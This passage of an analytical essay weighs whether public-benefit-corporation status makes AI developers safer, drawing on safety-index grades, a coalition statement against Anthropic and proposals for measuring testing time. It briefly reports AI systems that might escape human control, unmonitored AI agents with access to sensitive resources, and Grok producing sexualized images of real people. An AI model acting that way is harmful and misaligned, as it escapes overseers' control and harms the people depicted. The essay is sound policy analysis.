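Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how open they are about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, IBM, a conventional corporation, scored 95 out of 100, far ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI, also conventional, tied for last place with 14. IBM's score shows that a conventional corporation can choose to disclose a great deal, and IBM may do so because its business customers ask for the information. Its openness is not evidence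 that it would hold back a dangerous model, because it does not build models as powerful as the leading ones.

### OpenAI and xAI before and after they changed form

Comparing a company with itself over time removes some of the differences between founders and businesses. The table shows overall grades from all four editions of the AI Safety Index. It includes Google DeepMind because its legal form did not change.

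| Edition | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| July 2025 | C | C- | D |
| December 2025 | C+ | C | D |
| July 2026 | C | C | F |

OpenAI became a PBC on 28 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used evidence up to 8 November, 11 days later, so the C+ in that edition mostly reflects OpenAI's earlier capped-profit structure. OpenAI's grade therefore rose under that structure and slipped after it became a PBC.

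The slip is tiny, as OpenAI's latest score is only 0.02 short of a C+. In the meantime, the institute had also added indicators for serious incidents and military use to the index, and Trager had joined the panel. California's safety law took effect in January 2026, and competition intensified. Google DeepMind went through most of the same changes, and its grades followed a similar path even though its legal form stayed the same. The index provides no evidence that becoming a PBC made OpenAI safer or less safe.

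xAI has no grades from its time as a benefit corporation, because it gave up that status in May 2024, seven months before the first edition. Its grade later rose to a D and then fell to an F, all while it was a conventional company. It still ranked fourth of eight in the December 2025 edition, as Fortune (2025) reported, but was seventh of nine by July 2026.

Between those two editions, xAI became part of SpaceX, and regulators in several countries investigated it after Grok produced sexualized images of real people. It also did not return the institute's survey, though it had for the previous editions. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Any of these could have lowered the grade, and none follows from the charter change two years earlier.

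xAI also published more about safety after it dropped the status than before. In the same month, it joined other developers at a summit in Seoul in promising to publish a safety framework, and it released one in 2025. Pressure from governments and other companies probably explains this better than legal form does. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions while Zuckerberg controlled it throughout, and the institute gives it credit for a more detailed framework.

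### Why the ranking cannot show cause

Nine companies is a very small sample, and only two of them are PBCs. Among the five developers with American owners, the two PBCs would take the top two places by chance one time in ten. Adding one more PBC could change this comparison. Thinking Machines, reportedly a PBC, is not in the index. If it scored 0.5, the PBCs' average would fall from 2.47 to 1.81, below Google DeepMind's score.

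Anthropic and OpenAI are also not independent cases, because seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and brought many of the same ideas about testing with them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Founders with these concerns would probably have tested their models carefully in a conventional corporation too. As with ordinary PBCs, the founders' concern for safety may explain both the legal form and the good record.

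Differences in size and income make the comparison even harder. A rich company can pay for large testing teams and for people to write up the results, which a small company like Mistral may struggle to do. But money is not enough, since Meta is far richer than Anthropic and its score is half as high. Customers may also matter, because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which have more reason than casual users to read a system card before they buy.

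Laws and rivals can also hide an effect of legal form. California's disclosure rules now require even reluctant companies to produce much of what the experts grade. If PBC status made a board somewhat more willing to give its testers another two weeks, an index built on published documents could easily miss it. The lack of a clear effect in these ratings is therefore not good evidence that legal form has no effect.

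### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

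The argument is mainly about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The signatories say Anthropic warns that this could concentrate power and escape human control, yet is racing to achieve it first. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the center's supporting charges that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its promise to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

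The February change is documented, but the lobbying charge is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked bill Anthropic had drafted was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Some of the people behind the index signed the statement, including Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, one of the seven experts who did the grading. Their signing is consistent with the index's results. Anthropic ranked first overall with a C+ but got a D+ for existential safety, the area closest to the statement's main complaint, and no company scored higher in that area.

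A company can also test more carefully than its rivals and still be the most dangerous. If good testing halves the chance that a model of a given strength causes a disaster, but the company's models are strong enough to triple that chance, the overall chance is 50% higher. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to cause a fatal catastrophe.

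Ten days after the statement, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety". The idea is to show that a developer can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies start to compete on safety. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September, Anthropic had answered similar criticism from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned, by claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company cited its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and its Responsible Scaling Policy.

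The index supports Anthropic's claim to be ahead of its competitors but offers much less support for a race to the top. Of the eight companies the institute graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, only Meta improved, and four got worse. Anthropic's answers also don't address the charge that it is hurrying toward something it considers dangerous.

That charge also points to a weakness in the PBC form. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, warned in Constantin's report of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Directors who sincerely believed this could treat faster development as a public benefit. The safe harbor would probably protect them, and high marks for disclosure would not reveal their mistake.

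### Better measures of testing effort

The most useful measure might be the time between finishing a model and releasing it. OpenAI disclosed the approximate time for GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and went on sale the following March. Outside testers sometimes disclose how long they had access before release. METR, for example, said it had received access to OpenAI's o3 model three weeks before the model's release in 2025.

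A company could lengthen this period on paper by declaring a model finished sooner, and it might spend the time fixing bugs or waiting for chips. The figure would mean more if companies also reported how many people worked on the tests and which version of the model they tested.

Lists of planned tests would help with this. Medical researchers register a trial before it begins, so that nobody can quietly drop a measurement that turns out badly. A developer could do the same by publishing its planned tests before training ends, then listing in the system card any it dropped, shortened or added late. Some companies already disclose lapses after the fact. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers problems in how the company trained its models and an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. An outsider still needs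 the original plan to tell whether a missing test was dropped or never planned.

The share of computing power a company uses for safety would show what it is willing to give up, because the same chips could serve customers. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of very powerful AI. Fortune reported the next year that the team never received it. OpenAI more recently estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, but this covers only one kind of safety work. A company would have to define "safety" consistently, since research that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it easier to sell.

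The record most directly relevant to investor pressure would show how often testers or a safety committee asked for more time and how often someone refused. Zico Kolter's testimony about two formal delays at OpenAI provides a small part of this record. Refusals have to be compared with requests, because zero refusals would be reassuring if there had been 20 requests but could mean that staff had stopped asking if there had been none.

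These disclosures are scattered figures from different years, so researchers cannot use them to compare PBCs with conventional corporations. With regular figures, they could compare how companies respond when a rival launches a strong model. Suppose a PBC normally takes 60 days from finished model to release and a conventional developer takes 40, and after a rival's launch they take 50 and 20 days respectively. The original 20-day gap might only reflect more cautious founders. But the PBC cut 10 days under pressure and the conventional developer cut 20, so the PBC protected its testing better. Cautious founders might also be better at resisting pressure, so researchers would want to see the same pattern at several companies, and ideally at one that had changed its legal form without changing its leaders.
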